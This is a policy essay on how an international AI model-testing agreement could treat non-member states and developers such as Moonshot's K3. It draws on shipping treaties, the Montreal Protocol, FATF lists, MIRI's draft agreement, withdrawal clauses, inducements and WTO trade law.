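Among international agreements, shipping treaties have the simplest method for dealing with outsiders. Under MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, members must apply the treaty's requirements to visiting ships from non-member countries so that those ships get "no more favourable treatment" than members' ships. The safety treaty SOLAS has a similar rule. A port inspector doesn't need the home government's consent to board a ship, look for defects and detain it until the owner fixes them.

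Inspections appear to have improved ships. The Paris Memorandum countries, a mainly European group that coordinates its inspections, detained ships after about 9.5% of inspections in 2000 and 3.3% in 2010. They inspected badly run fleets more often and banned ships with repeated detentions. Owners also scrapped old ships during the decade, and oil companies ran their own checks, so inspections don't explain the whole decline. The figures also cover ships from every country, including many treaty members that enforced the rules poorly, so they give little separate evidence about non-parties.

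The method suits AI in one respect, because an institute can examine K3's weights without permission from Moonshot or China, much as an inspector can board a ship. The method is also the model for admitting foreign developers to a market only after a test.

A dangerous ship threatens a port only if it sails there, but someone can use a copy of K3 on a server in a non-member country to attack a hospital anywhere. Inspectors can also make an owner repair a ship before it leaves, but nobody can repair the copies of a model that people have already downloaded. The closest equivalent to a port is a large data centre. K3 needs so many chips that most companies will rent space in one to run it, and a government can inspect the data centre's operator. A model small enough to run on a laptop doesn't need a data centre, so these inspections can miss it.

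### Trade limits in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators. Article 4 requires members to stop trading these chemicals with non-members, and later to stop importing products that contain them. Paragraph 8 exempts a non-member if the members find that it fully complies and it has submitted data to prove this. The members granted this exemption to Colombia in 1992, before Colombia joined.

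Every UN member eventually joined. South Korea, which had export industries to protect, joined in 1992. As more countries joined, the market left for non-parties shrank, and staying out became more costly. But the members had also set up a fund in 1990 to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, so it is hard to separate the effect of the trade limits from that of the fund. Affordable substitutes also helped.

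Under the International AI Organization that Trager and colleagues proposed, members would have to exclude even a safe Chinese model such as K3 if China had no certificate. An exception for any state that met the testing standards would solve this problem, because China could comply without joining an organisation run by its rivals. Taiwan did something similar when it phased out CFCs and kept its export markets, although it could not join the Montreal Protocol.

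A trade ban would do less to limit the use of model weights than of CFCs. CFCs get used up, and a factory has to make and ship every new tonne, so a ban reduces the amount in use. Once a model has entered a country, people there can make a million copies without anything crossing the border again. A developer that gives its weights away also has few exports to lose.

The Protocol's members also considered banning products made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. The American model Inkling would raise the same difficulty. Its developer, Thinking Machines, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data, but Inkling contains none of Kimi's weights, and an inspector would struggle to prove the connection if Thinking Machines had not disclosed it.

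### The lists of the Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, pressures governments by naming them. In June 2000 it listed 15 countries and territories as non-cooperative, and it added eight more in 2001. It told members to warn their banks about dealing with the listed jurisdictions, and called for stronger countermeasures against a few, including Nauru. It did this without a treaty or the consent of those it listed.

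All 23 had left the list by October 2006. Russia, the largest country on it, passed a law against money laundering in 2001 and came off in 2002. The task force now keeps a "grey list" of countries that have agreed to fix weaknesses. IMF economists estimated in 2021 that being put on it reduced a country's capital inflows by an average 7.6% of GDP. The threat of listing is therefore serious, and many governments changed their laws because of it, although passing a law is easier than reducing money laundering. North Korea and Iran have stayed on the blacklist for years, which suggests that the method works poorly on governments already cut off from foreign banks.

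An AI version could list states that let developers train or host dangerous models without testing. Cloud companies and chip sellers would then take extra care with customers there. This might work well on a small country that wanted foreign data centres, since companies could take their investment elsewhere. China has its own large cloud companies and would be much harder to influence, especially if the members drawing up the list were all American allies.

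FATF's lists have force because money usually has to pass through a bank that can refuse the transfer. Someone who already has K3's weights can share them without any company's permission. A similar list for AI could make a government more careful about future releases, but it would not affect copies of models already released.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, proposes much harsher treatment of outsiders. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call for a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards AI far smarter than people. They think that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, another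 country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

In a later post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team explains how the coalition would deal with non-signatories. The coalition would first offer benefits for joining, including access to its computing clusters for approved uses, technical help and a contribution to monitoring costs. States that stayed out would lose access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Members would ban imports of AI services from those states and forbid their citizens to help with prohibited research anywhere.

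If a state still moved towards superintelligence, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks on the project, then to seizing or disabling its hardware. In extreme cases, members could destroy the hardware. The team compares this with the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions, which makes it a worrying precedent for a plan in which a single failure could be fatal.

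The limits on chips would also affect open-weight models. The plan prohibits more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold K3's 1,560 gigabytes of weights, so a small company with an unmonitored cluster would have to compress the model, use slower storage or choose a smaller model. Outside the coalition, enforcing the limit would depend on finding the chips.

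If MIRI is right that one reckless project could kill everyone, attacking a data centre may be defensible, but it would be disproportionate as a punishment for refusing a hacking test. MIRI's plan also assumes that China helps to lead the coalition. If China refuses, the members would have to threaten a nuclear power that has its own large stock of chips. An evaluation agreement could borrow the milder measures, such as limits on chips and imports, but it should leave out sabotage.

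### When a member wants to leave

A member may later regret joining, particularly if a state outside the agreement starts to catch up. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a pact between NATO's members and China to cap the computation used in training. It would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions under which AI development could safely speed up again. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the pact by two years or end it.

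Finke would also let a member withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. The period comes from an imagined case in which an outsider gets enough chips to match the leading members and begins to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the members would have time to respond before the outsider's was ready. Four months is fairly short for a treaty. Only 28% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had notice periods of four months or less. The Paris climate agreement requires a year, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years.

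Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI. The danger from non-signatories therefore weakens an agreement among its own members, because each wants to be able to withdraw if an outsider overtakes it.

MIRI is much more concerned about the danger from a state that withdraws. Under its draft, that state would spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and the coalition could still act against it afterwards. Few governments would agree to give up their computing power on those terms. Finke's approach is easier to accept, but a government could use the four months to prepare its own training run.

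Members have less need of a quick exit from a testing agreement than from a cap on training, because a 30-day test burdens them far less. A testing agreement should therefore require more than four months' notice. With only four months, a government whose developer releases a major model every six months could announce its withdrawal just after one release and be free before the next. A year's notice would cover at least one more model. A member that leaves should still be bound by its promises to protect other countries' secrets.

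### Inducements and penalties

The open-weight developer in the table refused because C was $11 million and L was $4 million. Governments could close this $7 million gap without penalties. Paying for the tests would reduce C by $2 million, and if a trustworthy tester halved the risk of leaks or failure, C would fall by another $4 million. The developer would then accept in return for any benefit worth more than $1 million, such as a faster review or a licence to rent more chips.

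The right benefit depends on who is refusing. A country without a leading lab may want technical help, or the kind of early access that American officials have discussed for "trusted partners". *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes proposals to offer such countries a share in joint research and the benefits of AI. It also cites a recommendation by Marta Ziosi and others for regional institutes to support states that lack their own. These would help a government that wants to cooperate but has no staff to do it.

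Access to Claude would be a poor reward for Moonshot, since Anthropic accuses it of copying Claude's answers. Chips would be more attractive but also more dangerous, because they would help Moonshot build its next model. Rewards can also encourage other developers to hold out for an offer, so governments should give companies that cooperated from the start at least as much as those that first refused.

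Penalties are easier to promise than rewards, and Scholefield and colleagues cite research that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. But penalties can make cooperation harder if the developer can't escape them by cooperating. By late 2026 the White House had accused Moonshot of theft, and the company faced a rule that could cut off its overseas computing. It had little reason to believe that submitting its next model to CAISI would improve its position. A government that wants a developer to cooperate should publish the test, say what the developer would regain by passing it, and keep complaints about distillation separate.

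### Retaliation and trade law

China can retaliate against penalties. On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Ten days later China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, chips and weapons. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, both governments suspended these measures for a year. China had other grievances at the time, but the deal showed that it could make the United States suspend an export restriction. A single ally that closed its market to Chinese models would be in a much weaker position than the United States, so allies have good reason to act together.

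China could also tell its developers to ignore foreign testers. No penalty on Moonshot would work then, because the company would fear its own government more. But Beijing's reaction to the DeepSeek order was fairly restrained. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to "politicizing technology and trade issues" and promised to protect Chinese companies, according to Bot Mutiny.

A country might also challenge the rules at the World Trade Organization. Members generally may not favour one foreign country over another, and where they have opened a service market, they must often treat foreign suppliers no worse than their own. A test that Claude and K3 both had to pass would be fairly easy to defend. A ban on models from every state outside an alliance would be harder to defend, particularly if it made no exception for safe models. The Montreal Protocol's exception for non-parties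 that comply is a useful precedent because it bases the restriction more on harm than on membership.

Governments can also invoke national security, but a WTO panel ruled in 2019 that it could review such claims, and other panels rejected American claims over steel and aluminium in 2022. Those rulings did not take effect because the United States appealed them to a body that has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019. China's complaint against American chip controls, filed in December 2022, is therefore unlikely to force Washington to change them. The European Union is more exposed to a case because it and China both belong to a substitute appeals system. A Chinese developer shut out of Europe without a fair test could ask Beijing to bring a case that might end in a binding ruling.
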